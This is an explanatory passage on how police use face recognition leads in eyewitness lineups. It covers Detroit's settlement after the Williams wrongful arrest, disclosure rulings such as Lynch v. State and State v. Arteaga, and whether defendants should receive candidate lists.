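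The rule may also let some guilty people go free. After a street robbery, for example, police may have only a still and a victim who saw the robber clearly. If they can't find anything else, they can't show the victim a lineup. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often leads are right, which few agencies measure.

Detroit had already accepted a similar rule in its settlement with Williams. Its police may not hold a lineup based on a face search lead unless independent and reliable evidence also links the suspect to the crime, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. They also may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. The city agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, and the court can enforce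 the agreement for four years.

The agreement also changes lineups. According to a summary by the ACLU (2024), police may not use the photograph that the search returned or tell the witness that there was a search. They must show the photographs one at a time and record how confident the witness is. The ban on mentioning the search addresses a clear fault in the Williams lineup. The rule about the photograph would have made no difference there, because the detective had already used a different one. The students in Argueta and colleagues' experiment also saw one face at a time, and they still picked the closest lookalike in a fifth of the lineups from the largest gallery. The experiment did not test showing all six faces together, which might have been worse.

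The settlement binds Detroit but not the state police, who produced the list and chose the ninth face. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) includes new forms for Detroit's own lead reports and for vetting them. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* explains that examiners must now give detectives, courts and lawyers critical information about a search, including anything that made it less reliable.

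### What defendants can find out

Most defendants have no such agreement to rely on. Rouse argues that prosecutors routinely disclose the lineup but not the search that came before it, a practice he calls "witness-washing". The case then looks like an ordinary eyewitness identification, and the defence has no reason to ask for a candidate list. He estimates that police use face recognition in tens or hundreds of thousands of investigations a year. Yet he counts only three appellate decisions that examined it between 2001, when a police department first adopted it, and 2025, and none of them assessed its reliability.

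In *Lynch v. State*, a Florida appeals court in 2018 upheld a refusal to grant the defendant relief under the Brady rule. This rule, named after a 1963 Supreme Court case, requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant. To overturn a conviction over a failure to disclose, the defendant generally has to show a reasonable probability that the evidence would have changed the outcome. That is difficult when the evidence is a candidate list, because a defendant who has never seen the other faces can't show how closely they resemble the offender, and so can't easily show that a jury would have doubted the identification.

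In the remaining case, *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court reversed a lower court's decision to deny the defendant discovery about the use of face recognition. Discovery is the process by which each side obtains information from the other before trial. The two rulings come from different states and apply different tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a defendant who gets the information before trial can have an expert examine it, and doesn't have to argue after the trial about faces the defence has never seen.

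A candidate list can help the defence because it shows that other people look like the offender. Rouse illustrates this with a case that didn't involve software. Richard Jones went to prison for a robbery in 2000, and other prisoners told him he looked just like a man called Ricky. This was Richard Amos, who had lived at an address connected with the crime. When lawyers showed a witness photographs of the two men side by side, the witness could not tell them apart. A court vacated Jones's conviction after he had spent nearly two decades in prison. Every face search produces a list of possible doubles, whereas Jones learned of his by chance.

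In the Williams case, the lists would have given the defence the eight photographs that the algorithm ranked above Williams's, possibly of fewer than eight people. The defence could then have asked where those people were on the day of the theft and why the examiner had rejected them. The higher ranks would not have proved that any of the photographs showed the thief, because the right person can easily come ninth when the still is poor.

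The score alone would be less useful. If Williams's photograph had scored 900 out of 1,000, a jury might have read that as a 90% chance of guilt, and disclosing the score would have hurt him. Giving the defence the whole list also exposes up to 242 other people to suspicion, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the crime. A judge could limit that harm by restricting who sees the photographs.
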